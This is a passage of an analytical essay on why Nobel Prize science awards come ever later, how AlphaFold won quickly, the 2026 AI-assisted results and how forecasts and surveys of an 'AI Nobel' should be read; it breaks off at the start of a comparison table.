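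A backlog could lengthen the wait even if checking took no longer than it did in 1901. Suppose a field produces 1.25 worthy discoveries a year, and the committee rewards one a year, always the oldest. After t years the committee has rewarded t discoveries, which the field produced in its first t/1.25 = 0.8t years. The discovery that wins in year t is therefore 0.2t years old. After 125 years, this 25% surplus would produce a lag of 25 years, which is close to the real figure. The lag in this example grows at a constant rate. If the number of worthy discoveries per year were also rising, the lag would grow at an increasing rate, as it does in the real data.

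The number of prizes is limited, although real committees do not choose the oldest discoveries first. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, told Nature that the number of breakthroughs may be rising too fast for the prizes to keep up. Yin also mentioned "sleeping beauties", works whose importance people recognise only years or decades later. John Ioannidis, who studies how research works, suggests that the three-person limit could also steer committees away from results for which they cannot single out three people.

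Becattini and colleagues favour a gloomier explanation, that great discoveries in fundamental science are becoming rarer, so committees have to look further back to find them. They reason that longer lives, longer training and larger numbers of scientists affect all fields about equally, and so cannot explain why the lag grew fastest in physics. They reject the backlog explanation on two grounds. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2014), the version they published in Physics Today, notes that some recent discoveries, such as graphene and the accelerating expansion of the universe, won quickly. They also argue that if breakthroughs were as common as ever, exceptional ones should be too, but they do not see as many.

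None of this is very convincing. A committee with a long list of candidates can still reward an exceptional discovery quickly, so a few quick prizes don't rule out a backlog. Recent exceptional discoveries may seem scarce only because people often need decades to recognize them. Results are also harder to confirm in some fields than in others, which could explain why delays grew faster in physics without any decline in discovery. The gap between physics and medicine has since almost closed, with delays of 28 and 29 years in the 2010s according to the 2022 study.

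Prize delays may have grown because of a backlog of deserving discoveries or because science has slowed. When the letter to Nature appeared, Knight Science Journalism found the second explanation counterintuitive, because choosing the best from a short list ought to be easier, but a committee with few recent candidates might choose easily and still choose old work. Both explanations predict that committees will reward older and older discoveries, so data on award lags cannot decide between them. The list of candidates who have not won could, because it should be growing if there is a backlog and shrinking or getting weaker if science has slowed. However, nominations stay secret for at least 50 years, so historians can follow that list only to the mid-1970s, before much of the increase in delays.

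Committees may add to the delay by avoiding the same narrow field several years in a row, so that good work in a popular area has to wait. 杜 and 王 (2026) relay this suggestion in *664位自然科学类诺奖得主，走过了怎样的基础研究之路*, a data analysis in a Chinese news outlet. Nobody seems to have measured how much delay this adds. Two regression studies have examined other influences, and their findings agree on little.

The 2022 study that Nature cites tested whether citations, an earlier major prize and sharing the Nobel went with a shorter wait. The wait was about 0.1% to 0.2% shorter for papers with 1% more citations, depending on the field. The earlier prize was the Lasker Award, an American prize for medical research. Chemistry laureates who already had a Lasker waited 56% less, but it had no clear effect in medicine, the award's own field. Only about 8% of recent chemistry laureates, roughly eight people, had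 a Lasker, so the chemistry result deserves little weight.

The 2022 study found that sharing a chemistry prize was associated with a 31% shorter wait, and attributed this to committees splitting prizes to clear a backlog. But *Sweden is calling* (Polemis and Stengos, 2021) found that each additional chemistry winner was associated with a wait about two years longer. Different definitions may explain the conflict. The 2022 study counted any prize with more than one winner that year as shared, while Polemis and Stengos counted only people who shared it for the same research. Sharing can't reliably explain differences in waiting time until someone tests both definitions on the same data.

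Polemis and Stengos also found that a theoretical contribution added about three years to the wait on average, and four or five in physics and chemistry. That fits Schindler's finding that theorists often have to wait for an experiment. Their data need some caution because the minimum lag they report is five years, whereas AIP's *Nobels by the Numbers* (2018) records that Chen Ning Yang and T. D. Lee won in 1957 for a paper published in 1956. They also estimate a slight downward trend in the lag over time after allowing for other factors, although their graph of the raw lags rises.

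### The discoveries that never win

Every study of award lags described so far uses only data on winners. This leaves out discoveries that have no known lag, either because they are still waiting for a prize or because their discoverers died without one. Statisticians call this kind of gap in the data censoring, and it can make waits look much shorter than they are.

Grouping prizes by year of discovery can understate the lag for recent work. A discovery from 2010 can appear in today's data only if it won within 16 years, so the average lag of the 2010 discoveries that have won so far is at most 16 years, even if most of that year's best work will eventually wait 40. Becattini and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping prizes by award year. They point out that future prizes will add new points to their graphs but cannot move the old ones.

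Grouping by award year does not account for discoveries that never win. Suppose that chemists make ten Nobel-level discoveries in one year. Four win, after 10, 15, 25 and 30 years, and the other six never do. A new discovery of this quality would have a two in ten chance of winning within 20 years. Counting only the winners, whose average wait was 20 years, would put the chance at five in ten, because two of the four had won by then.

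The real proportions are unknown, but many strong candidates have gone without a prize. The 1925 physics prize went to James Franck and Gustav Hertz for experiments more than ten years old. Gingras and Wallace count 16 nominees that year who never won. They included Arnold Sommerfeld and Paul Langevin, who had been extremely well known for at least 20 years and had already been nominated several times. A nomination does not prove that someone did Nobel-level work, but it would be odd if none of the 16 had. Robert Brout's case is clearer, because the Academy rewarded his co-author for the same theory. Brout had waited 47 years when he died in 2011, and the average delays exclude him because he never won.

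Censoring can also mislead people who are looking for causes. Polemis and Stengos found that the wait was two to four months shorter for each year older a scientist was at the time of the discovery, and they concluded that committees favour older candidates. The same pattern would appear even if committees paid no attention to age, though they may indeed hurry to reward older scientists because they cannot reward the dead. Someone who makes a discovery at 30 can wait 40 years and still collect the prize, but someone who makes one at 65 is unlikely to live that long, so the long waits of older discoverers are missing from the data.

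The standard remedy is to follow every candidate discovery from the date it was made and count those without a prize as "no prize yet". This requires a list of Nobel-level discoveries chosen without regard to who won, and the compilers would first have to agree on what "Nobel-level" means.

### Whether laureates will die waiting

Becattini and colleagues also projected how old future laureates will be when they win. They fitted the same kind of exponential curve to laureates' ages and found growth of about 0.40% a year in physics, 0.34% in chemistry and 0.20% in medicine. They then compared the curves with United Nations projections of life expectancy in the United States, which has produced the most laureates. The average age at the award in physics and chemistry would be higher than life expectancy by 2100. In Physics Today, they concluded that potential laureates in those fields would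 most likely die before they could win.

So far, laureates' ages have roughly followed the projected curves. According to 杜 and 王, the average science laureate was about 50 at the start of the twentieth century and 67.9 from 2001 to 2026. The average age therefore grew by nearly 0.3% a year, in the middle of the projected range. Most of the increase comes from longer waits. Polemis and Stengos cite an estimate that the age at which laureates did their great work rose by about six years over the twentieth century, a third of the 18-year increase in their age at the award. Akst reports that the medicine laureates of 1983 to 2015 were 7.6 years older than those of 1950 to 1982 but had done the work at about the same age.

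The average age of laureates is still about ten years below American life expectancy, which is in the high seventies. Whether it will catch up depends heavily on the curve used to project it. Growth of 0.4% a year from 67.9 in 2014 gives an average of about 96 in 2100. A straight line through the same past data gives about 82, which might never exceed life expectancy, since that is rising too.

The exponential curves for physics are also inconsistent with each other. If the average lag was 28 years in 2014 and grows by 1.2% a year, it will be about 79 years in 2100. A laureate aged 96 that year would have made the discovery at 17. At least one of the two trends has to slow long before then.

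Most candidates could still live long enough to win even if the average age of winners overtook life expectancy, because life expectancy at birth includes everyone who dies young. A scientist who has already reached 40 can expect to live longer than that, and some live far longer. Henri Kagan won this year's chemistry prize at 95. The average age of winners also cannot keep rising with the delay, because only living people can win. If delays keep growing, more candidates will die without a prize and never count towards the average, which will then level off. Measuring how many people the delay excludes would require counting those deaths, which a graph of laureates' ages leaves out.

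Santo Fortunato, who co-wrote the projection, told Harmsen that the prize could be opened to people who have died. Lidin objected that this would make the prize less visible, because honoring living people shows the public that science is "something that is happening today".

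## AlphaFold and other cases of fast, slow and missing recognition

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry honoured one piece of work that was 21 years old and another that was four. Half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who in 2003 designed a protein unlike any other. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for AlphaFold 2, which they presented in 2020. The average lag, 12.5 years, is far from both, so individual cases give a better idea of why some work wins quickly and other work waits half a century.

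### How AlphaFold won

A protein is a chain made from 20 kinds of amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that determines what the protein can do. Finding one shape by experiment could take months or years. Researchers had been trying since the 1970s to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids alone.

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network, trained on the many structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive, uses these hints to estimate how the positions relate to each other and then places every amino acid in space. The program runs its answer through the network several more times and gives each part of the result a confidence score.

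Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have tested protein structure prediction every two years. They collect proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not published, and ask teams to predict them blind. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to an experimental result. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was just under one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms. DeepMind published the method and the code in July 2021. A year later it released predictions for about 200 million proteins, nearly all that were known.

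The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024) justifies the award by saying that AlphaFold 2 had solved a 50-year-old problem and that more than two million people in 190 countries had used it, for instance to understand antibiotic resistance and picture enzymes that can break down plastic. The chemistry committee also wrote that the three laureates' work had "opened up a new era of biochemical and biological research" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). These reasons match Bengt Nordén's three criteria of usefulness, impact and a door to further understanding. The number of users probably did most to speed up the award, because it let the committee point to existing benefits.

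Grove's figure of two years from AlphaFold's launch to the prize is right only if the launch means the release of the 200 million structures in 2022. The wait was three years from the 2021 paper, four years from the 2020 contest, and six years from the first AlphaFold, which entered the same contest in 2018. All of these are very short compared with the recent average for chemistry of about 30 years.

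### Which kind of "AI Nobel" this was

Under a strict reading, AlphaFold satisfies none of the four meanings. It was not an AI laureate, because the prize went to people. AlphaFold 2 only predicts protein structures, so it falls far short of matching Nobel winners' ability across most disciplines.

The 2024 chemistry prize is the closest fit to a prize for an AI's discovery. The Academy counted 200 million protein structures among the achievements, and AlphaFold 2 predicted all of them. John Kendrew and Max Perutz won the 1962 chemistry prize for finding the structures of two proteins, because nobody had worked out such a structure before. AlphaFold 2 mass-produces protein structures, but the hundred-millionth is not a discovery of that rank. The Academy also wrote in its press release that Hassabis and Jumper predicted the structures with the model's help, which is how one would describe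 an instrument. People chose the problem, designed the network and decided what to train it on.

Building AlphaFold 2 was certainly a Nobel-level discovery, but humans made it. A loosely worded forecast, such as one that says only that AI will "help make" a Nobel-level discovery, would be close to true on the day it was made, because a generous judge could point to any of the biology that already depends on AlphaFold.

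The physics prize awarded the same week is a clearer case. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won it for work on artificial neural networks, and the Academy was not rewarding anything an AI system had discovered. In 1982 Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and can restore damaged ones, using mathematics that physicists had developed for magnetic materials. Hinton and colleagues built on it in the mid-1980s with a network that learns the typical features of its data. The two waited about 40 years for the prize. Their methods were general, so there was no single problem whose solution would have proved their value, and for decades computers were too slow and data too scarce to show what such networks could do. AlphaFold 2, which builds distantly on this work, was recognized in about a tenth of the time because it answered a question that biologists had already agreed on.

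### Fast prizes and slow ones

| Work | Discovery | Prize | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature superconductivity | 1986 | 1987 | 1 |
| Gravitational waves | 2015 | 2017 | 2 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | 2024 | 4 |
| Hopfield's neural network | 1982 | 2024 | 42 |
| Rous's tumour virus | 1911 | 1966 | 55 |
| Ruska's electron microscope | 1931 | 1986 | 55 |

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but until 1986 every known one had to be colder than about 23 degrees above absolute zero. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, saw signs of superconductivity at around 30 degrees in a ceramic of barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen. They cautiously included the word "possible" in the title of their paper, published in September. Other laboratories could mix and bake the same ingredients, and groups in Tokyo and Houston had confirmed the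 result by the end of the year. Early in 1987 a related material superconducted at 93 degrees, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. The Academy gave Bednorz and Müller the prize that October.

Gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein predicted in 1916, were much harder to find, but their discovery won a prize almost as quickly. On 14 September 2015 the two detectors of the LIGO project, about 3,000 kilometres apart in the United States, picked up the same signal within seven milliseconds of each other. Its shape matched what Einstein's theory predicts for two merging black holes. LIGO's scientists announced the detection on 11 February 2016, eleven days after nominations for that year's prize had closed, so Rainer Weiss, Barry Barish and Kip Thorne won in 2017. Weiss had worked out the design of such a detector in 1972, 45 years before the prize.

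Peyton Rous, a pathologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, waited 55 years for his Nobel Prize. In work published in 1911, he ground up a tumour from a hen, passed the material through a filter too fine for cells, and injected the liquid into healthy chickens. They developed the same kind of tumour, so something smaller than a cell had to be causing it. But researchers who tried the same thing with mammals mostly failed, nobody could see a virus at the time, and the finding was easy to dismiss as a peculiarity of chickens. Opinion changed only in the 1950s, after others had found tumour viruses in mammals, including one that causes leukaemia in mice. Rous won the medicine prize in 1966, at 87. If he had died at 80, he would have missed it, as Robert Brout missed his.

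Difficulty of proof explains that wait but not Ernst Ruska's, because the usefulness of his invention had been beyond dispute for decades before he won. In Berlin in 1931, Ruska and Max Knoll built the first electron microscope, which forms images with electrons instead of light. By 1933 Ruska had one that showed finer detail than any light microscope, and Siemens was selling electron microscopes by the end of the decade. In 1974 George Palade and two other cell biologists won the medicine prize for discoveries that relied heavily on the instrument. Ruska didn't receive his share of the physics prize until 1986, 17 years after Knoll died. The other half of that year's prize went to Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which was only five years old and may have reminded the Academy of Ruska's work.

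So quick proof seems close to necessary for a quick prize, but it is far from enough. In the three fast cases in the table, people had agreed beforehand what would count as success. Laboratories could measure whether a material lost its electrical resistance, physicists had calculated the shape of a gravitational wave before they detected one, and the CASP organisers had the correct protein structures but had not released them. Outsiders could also check the claims for themselves: other laboratories made the ceramic, LIGO had a second detector, and biologists could compare AlphaFold's predictions with their own unpublished structures. Rous had a surprising result that others could repeat in chickens, but there was no agreed test of whether it applied to cancer in general.

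### A proof without a category

AI systems produced at least two results in 2026 that people discuss in the same terms as Nobel-winning work. One was verified the day after its release. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". Claude is Anthropic's AI model. The proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, too many for anyone to referee, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified it on 21 November.

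Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so whether the proof is a Nobel-level discovery depends on the wording of the forecast, and waiting longer will not settle it. If importance is the only standard, a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics seems to qualify, though someone who insists on Nordén's criterion of usefulness might hesitate. If the forecaster had a new drug or a new law of physics in mind, the proof does not count. Traders on the Manifold question could now argue about whether mathematics is a "legitimate field", though the theorem is clearly not obscure.

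### An enzyme system without a function

The second result is in biology, where a Nobel Prize is possible. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced that Claude agents, copies of the model that work on their own, had found an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of these, which Anthropic named ART, combines a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

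Nobody knew in mid-October what ART does. Laboratory tests by Anthropic's scientists showed that the row of repeats produces separate short RNA molecules during an infection, so the repeats probably do something. However, the technical report acknowledges that the scientists have not shown the enzyme to be active, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Many biologists thought "discovery" was too strong a word. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

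The history of CRISPR supports that biologist. A Japanese team noticed the strange repeats in a bacterium in 1987 and said it did not know what they were for. In 2005 researchers realised that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses, and two years later others showed that this DNA protects bacteria against those viruses. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna turned the system into a programmable tool in 2012 and won the chemistry prize in 2020. The prize came eight years after the tool and 33 years after the discovery of the repeats, and nobody from the 1987 team shared it. Claude's finding corresponds roughly to the 1987 step. Stefan Hell made the same point to Grove with a comparison to Leif Erikson, who reached America nearly 500 years before Columbus without changing the world.

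It is also unclear whether Claude made the discovery first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of it, but had shared unpublished work with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre told CNN in October that it was "essentially the same finding". He doesn't allege deliberate copying, but he suspects that more prior knowledge and human direction went into the search than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART. Both accounts could be true, since two groups often find the same thing independently. Outsiders cannot tell whether that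 happened here, because they have no access to Mestre's unpublished files or Claude's training data.

### Who would be the laureates

Suppose ART turns out to be a better gene editor than CRISPR, hospitals everywhere use it by 2040, and the Academy wants to reward it. The Academy would have to choose at most three people to receive the prize.

The prize could go to Claude's developers, since Hassabis and Jumper won for developing AlphaFold 2. But Hassabis and Jumper set out to solve protein structure, whereas Claude's developers did not set out to find enzymes. A general-purpose model also has many developers, and if it contributed to ten major discoveries, they would have an equal claim to all ten. The Academy probably wouldn't give them ten prizes. A single prize for creating the model seems more likely, and it would honour the science behind AI, as Hopfield and Hinton's prize did.

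The users have a better claim in principle. Palade's prize shows that people can win for what they saw through an instrument someone else invented, and can even win before the inventor does. *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (Geo News, 2026) quotes Georg Nagel, one of the 2026 medicine laureates, as saying of AI's answers that "we have to check if this is really true". Someone who checks an answer and sees its use has done part of what committees reward. Alpöge would probably qualify if mathematics had a Nobel Prize, because he guided the approach to the Riemann proof. However, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

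The users' claim is weaker for ART. Anthropic says that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, and a prompt that any competent biologist could have written hardly counts as a driving force. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, lists six human authors and not Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, it describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. A company has reason to understate the human contribution to advertise its model, or to overstate it to win a prize for its staff, so a committee would do better to rely on the agents' session logs than on company announcements.

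If CRISPR is any guide, the most likely laureates are the people who later find out what ART does and make it useful, and they may have no connection with Anthropic or Copenhagen. If an AI system did that part too, the candidates would again argue over prompts and priority. Mathematicians are already having such an argument about the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. OpenAI announced in September that a model had helped to solve it, and Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, describes a subsequent dispute over the use of data.

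It is also possible that nobody would win for the discovery, because the Academy can reward a different one that year instead of settling a dispute over credit.

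## What the dated forecasts and surveys claim

People who predict the date of an AI Nobel seldom specify how much of the work the AI must do, although that would determine who gets the credit for a finding like ART. They also mean different things by "Nobel", so two forecasts with the same deadline can be about different events.

### A discovery in April 2027

Jack Clark made his forecast in a lecture on 20 May 2026, according to HAI Lab (2026), the Oxford research group that hosted it. In *Import AI 458*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) wrote that in April 2027 a team of humans and an AI system would make "a discovery that will subsequently get a Nobel Prize". This is more precise than the 12-month deadline that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted from The Guardian. Clark describes the text as an essay based on the speech, but the lecture's co-organiser calls it the full transcript in Cosmos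 Institute's *Explore the future, or retreat from the present* (2026), so Clark probably said something very close to this.

The word "subsequently" confirms that the prize may come later than the discovery. It is less clear whether he means the discovery will come in April 2027 or by April 2027. Anthropic announced ART in September 2026, so if it wins a prize in 2050, he will have been right only if he meant "by April 2027".

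Clark doesn't mention the AI system's share of the work either. He probably means more than routine help, because the same list predicts that companies run by AI systems on their own will earn tens of millions of dollars by November 2027, and that AI systems will be able to design their own successors by December 2028. Many scientists already use AI to write code and search the literature, so by 2027 almost any research group could call itself a team of humans and an AI system. If that were enough, he would be predicting little more than that somebody will do prize-winning work around then, which is true of most years.

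The forecast is also very hard to refute, though it could come true at any October announcement. Someone could win in 2070 for work done in April 2027, so a critic couldn't be sure that no such prize was coming until everyone who was doing research that year had died. Clark doesn't attach a probability either. If his flat statement were treated as 100% and the forecast failed, it would get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, which is probably harsher than he intended.

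### Dates from 2030 to 2075

Sam Rodriques is the chief executive of FutureHouse, a San Francisco laboratory that builds AI systems for science. In October 2025, in the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, he said that AI could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel "by 2030 at the latest". He expects AI in science to develop in stages. Most scientists now use it as an assistant for particular tasks. In the next stage, it would form and evaluate its own hypotheses by searching the literature and analysing data. An early example is a system built by James Zou's group at Stanford University. Given a published paper and its genetic data, the system found that certain immune cells in people with COVID-19 are more likely to swell up as they die, an idea not explored in the paper. In the last stage, AI would choose its own research questions and perform its own experiments without needing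 a human.

The 2030 date follows directly from the description of this last stage, so Rodriques presumably has an autonomous system in mind. Unlike most other forecasters, he also names the fields he thinks are most likely: materials science and the treatment of diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. But "by 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and "could make" might mean only that AI will be capable of the discovery. Rodriques leads a laboratory that is trying to build this kind of system, so he knows the technology well and has a reason to be optimistic about it.

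Ross King, who studies chemical engineering at the University of Cambridge, is an organiser of Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge. He finds it "almost certain that AI systems will get good enough to win Nobel prizes" and is unsure only whether this will take 10 years or 50, which means 2035 or 2075 counting from 2025. The article presents King as an optimist who thinks an AI scientist might succeed before the challenge's date of 2050, but much of his range falls after 2050, and all of it falls after Rodriques's deadline. King did not assign probabilities to 2035 or 2075.

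Kitano's 2050 date is a target, not necessarily a prediction. It has the strictest condition on autonomy, but the condition comes in two versions. The challenge's wording is "fully or highly autonomously", which might allow occasional human help, while the article also describes a system that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and analyses data without human intervention. ART would fail the stricter version because Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work, but it might pass the looser one if it turned out to be important enough. Somebody would then have to judge whether the discovery was on a par with top-level human research, as the challenge requires. The organisers have also discussed how to fund a prize for AI scientists, so they may not be counting on the Academy to decide.

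### Reasons for doubt

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, dismisses as hype the idea that a machine will make a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists. He argues that AI systems will find it hard to ask fresh questions because they have no experience of the world beyond the data that people give them. One study that Scientific American cites supports this view. In it, a model learned to predict how a planet orbits its star but could not reproduce the laws of physics that govern the orbit.

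Kambhampati is also "very supportive of claims that AI can accelerate science". The disagreement is about whether AI can do without people, so he could accept Clark's forecast, which includes a human team, while rejecting Rodriques's.

Yolanda Gil thinks an AI scientist would need meta-reasoning, the ability to evaluate and adjust its own reasoning. She says large language models have taken attention away from work on such abilities. If that continues, she expects Nobel-worthy discoveries by AI to be far off. She believes progress would be much faster if a government put a billion dollars into fundamental research.

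The best evidence on the sceptical side comes from a study of 57 AI agents by Doug Downey's team at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The agents completed specific scientific tasks about 70% of the time, but succeeded only 1% of the time when they had to come up with an idea, run an experiment and write a full report on the results.

These two figures are closer than they seem. If a project consists of n steps in a row and an agent completes each with probability p, it completes them all with probability pⁿ. At 70% per step, an agent would complete a 13-step project 0.7¹³ of the time, or about 1%. At 95% per step, it would succeed 0.95¹³ of the time, or about 51%. Real steps are not independent, and a complete report is still far from a Nobel-level discovery. But the calculation shows how a fairly ordinary improvement in reliability could quickly make a 1% success rate out of date.

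All of these doubts date from October 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Claude, a large language model, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with Gil's pessimism about such models, although mathematics needs no laboratory. The proof is weaker evidence against Kambhampati, because Bernhard Riemann had posed the question 167 years earlier and a mathematician guided the approach. Michael Levitt, who won the chemistry prize in 2013, told Grove in July 2026 that he had been "completely blown away in the past year" by AI, but he gave no forecast date.

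### Anthropic's forecast of ability

The earliest date, late 2026 or early 2027, comes from Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the US government and concerns only AI's ability.

That period has now begun, and the evidence so far is uneven. In mathematics, one of the disciplines Anthropic listed, few living people could match a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In biology, Claude found the enzyme ART but did not work out what it does, which is surely part of a laureate's skill. Without a pass mark for each discipline, a supporter of the forecast could cite the proof and a critic could cite the enzyme, and neither could show that the other is wrong.

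### The Anthropic survey

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report for Anthropic that 91% of the company's responding staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. 박 (2026) describes the survey method in a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults online between 11 and 23 August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees, from every department, between 9 and 12 August. Both groups saw eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and indicated when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not companies would use AI for it.

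It is unclear what making a Nobel-level discovery "as well as a skilled professional" would involve, because most skilled scientists never make one. The wording works better for a task like writing emails. Some respondents may have said yes because they expect AI to become as good as an ordinary researcher, which is a much lower standard than making Nobel-level discoveries.

The 39% also comes from at most about 5,500 people, because Morning Consult asked half of the public sample about 2030 and the other half about 2027. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues left these answers out. Including them would have lowered the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery to be possible by 2030 to between 31% and 34%. Employees had no "don't know" option but could skip questions. Sacher and colleagues weighted the public sample to match the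 US population by age, education, income and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that weighting may not correct for the fact that everyone in it had volunteered for an online panel.

When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions between 17 and 24 September, the 39% had risen to 44%. None of the other answers changed as much. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than two or three points with samples of this size. ART was announced the day before the second survey ended, so the announcement cannot explain much of the rise. Public opinion may be changing quickly, or people may have no settled view on such an unfamiliar question.

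The 91% is the share of surveyed employees who answered yes, not a probability. If every employee thought the chance was 60%, all of them might answer yes, and the survey would report 100%. 박 notes that Sacher and colleagues repeatedly stress that the staff's answers are not Anthropic's plans or official outlook. The 9% who said no apparently disagree with what the company told the government in 2025, because a system as able as Nobel winners in most disciplines should be able to make a Nobel-level discovery.

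"Able to make" is also a weaker claim than "has made". A system that first became able to make a Nobel-level discovery in December 2030 would satisfy the survey question, even if it then discovered nothing for years because nobody gave it a laboratory or a good problem. Anyone who expects AI to make such a discovery by 2030 should also expect it to be able to by then, but some people who said yes to the ability presumably don't expect the discovery by that date. The survey percentages are therefore best treated as upper limits on the share who think AI will have made a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

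Some respondents may have thought the question was about winning the prize. The instruction to consider only technical possibility should have discouraged this, but most people associate "Nobel" with the prize, and members of the public answering an online survey may overlook the suffix "-level". Anyone who imagined an AI system receiving the prize would have had good reason to answer no. Others who remembered the 2024 prizes might have mistakenly thought that AI had already won.

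This confusion could explain the whole gap between staff and public only if about 57% of the public had thought of an award and answered no. If a quarter had done so, the share of the rest answering yes would be 39/75, or 52%, still far below the staff's 91%. The two groups also differ on questions that do not use the word "Nobel". Sacher and colleagues report that more than half of the staff think AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers think so about their own jobs.

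Staff may be more optimistic because they use the latest models every day, or because optimists are more likely to join an AI company. Among staff, 59% say that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But much of Anthropic's work is writing software, and programmers' gains are weak evidence of how quickly AI will solve problems in biology.

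### Questions on forecasting sites

In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for when an AI will first win a Nobel Prize was June 2039. The 70 forecasters collectively put a 25% chance on it happening before 27 November 2029 and a 25% chance on after 2081, including 13.6% on after 2199.

The median probably reflects what people thought about AI some years ago. Metaculus showed the same median and quartiles in July 2025, when 69 people had answered. Only one more person answered over the next eleven months, even though AI changed enormously in that time.

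The question was open in 2026, so the site evidently did not count the 2024 prizes to people who had built AI systems. Forecasters may disagree about whether a human winning for an AI's discovery would count. If the AI itself must be the laureate, a 25% chance before the end of 2029 looks far too high, because an AI system cannot win under the present rules.

The dates also imply that the yearly chance falls over time, from about 8% between June 2026 and late 2029 to about 4% from then until 2039, and less than 2% from 2039 to 2081. This is odd because one might expect the chance to rise as AI improves and the prize-awarding bodies get used to it. The forecasters may be divided, with some expecting an AI Nobel soon on a generous reading of the question and others taking the statutes literally and doubting that it will ever happen. But a single forecaster who was unsure whether the event was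 possible at all would produce the same pattern.

A single condition can make a resolution rule much more reliable. Manifold also had a market on whether AlphaFold's creators would win a Nobel Prize. Its rule accepted a prize in any category, but only if it was specifically for their contributions to AlphaFold. Without that condition, a prize to Demis Hassabis for something else would have counted.

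One Manifold trader suggested using the AlphaFold market to settle the question of a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. The discovery would count as Nobel-worthy if AlphaFold won a Nobel or if its odds of winning stayed above 95%. This rule avoids having to judge AlphaFold's importance directly. But AlphaFold won, and people had made that discovery, so the rule would have produced a yes without establishing that an AI had discovered anything.

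Forecasters can also overestimate how long the Nobel committees will take. On Metaculus, 30 forecasters answering *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?* (citizen, 2021) settled on August 2027. The award came in October 2023, nearly four years earlier, for research that had made the mRNA vaccines possible. The research was much older than the pandemic, but hundreds of millions of people quickly benefited from it. A medical discovery by an AI system could have the same advantage, though this is only one case. The page for that question also lists the AI question with a median of December 2041, again from 70 forecasters, so the median can shift by two and a half years without any change in the number of people answering.

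Expert panels are an alternative to small groups of volunteers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a series of surveys that began in June 2025. One of the first three covered the use of AI in scientific discovery. The institute also uses superforecasters, most of whom qualified by scoring in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. Their accuracy has held up over several years, but it was measured on geopolitical questions that had clear answers fairly soon. Nobody knows whether it extends to questions whose answers people may dispute, such as whether a discovery is of Nobel calibre.

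### Which forecasts can be compared

Clark's forecast counts as a forecast of a prize for an AI's discovery only if the AI system does most of the work. King and the survey respondents were judging whether AI would be capable enough, but unlike Anthropic, they did not require that ability across most disciplines.

| Meaning | Who | When | Date given | Role of the AI system |
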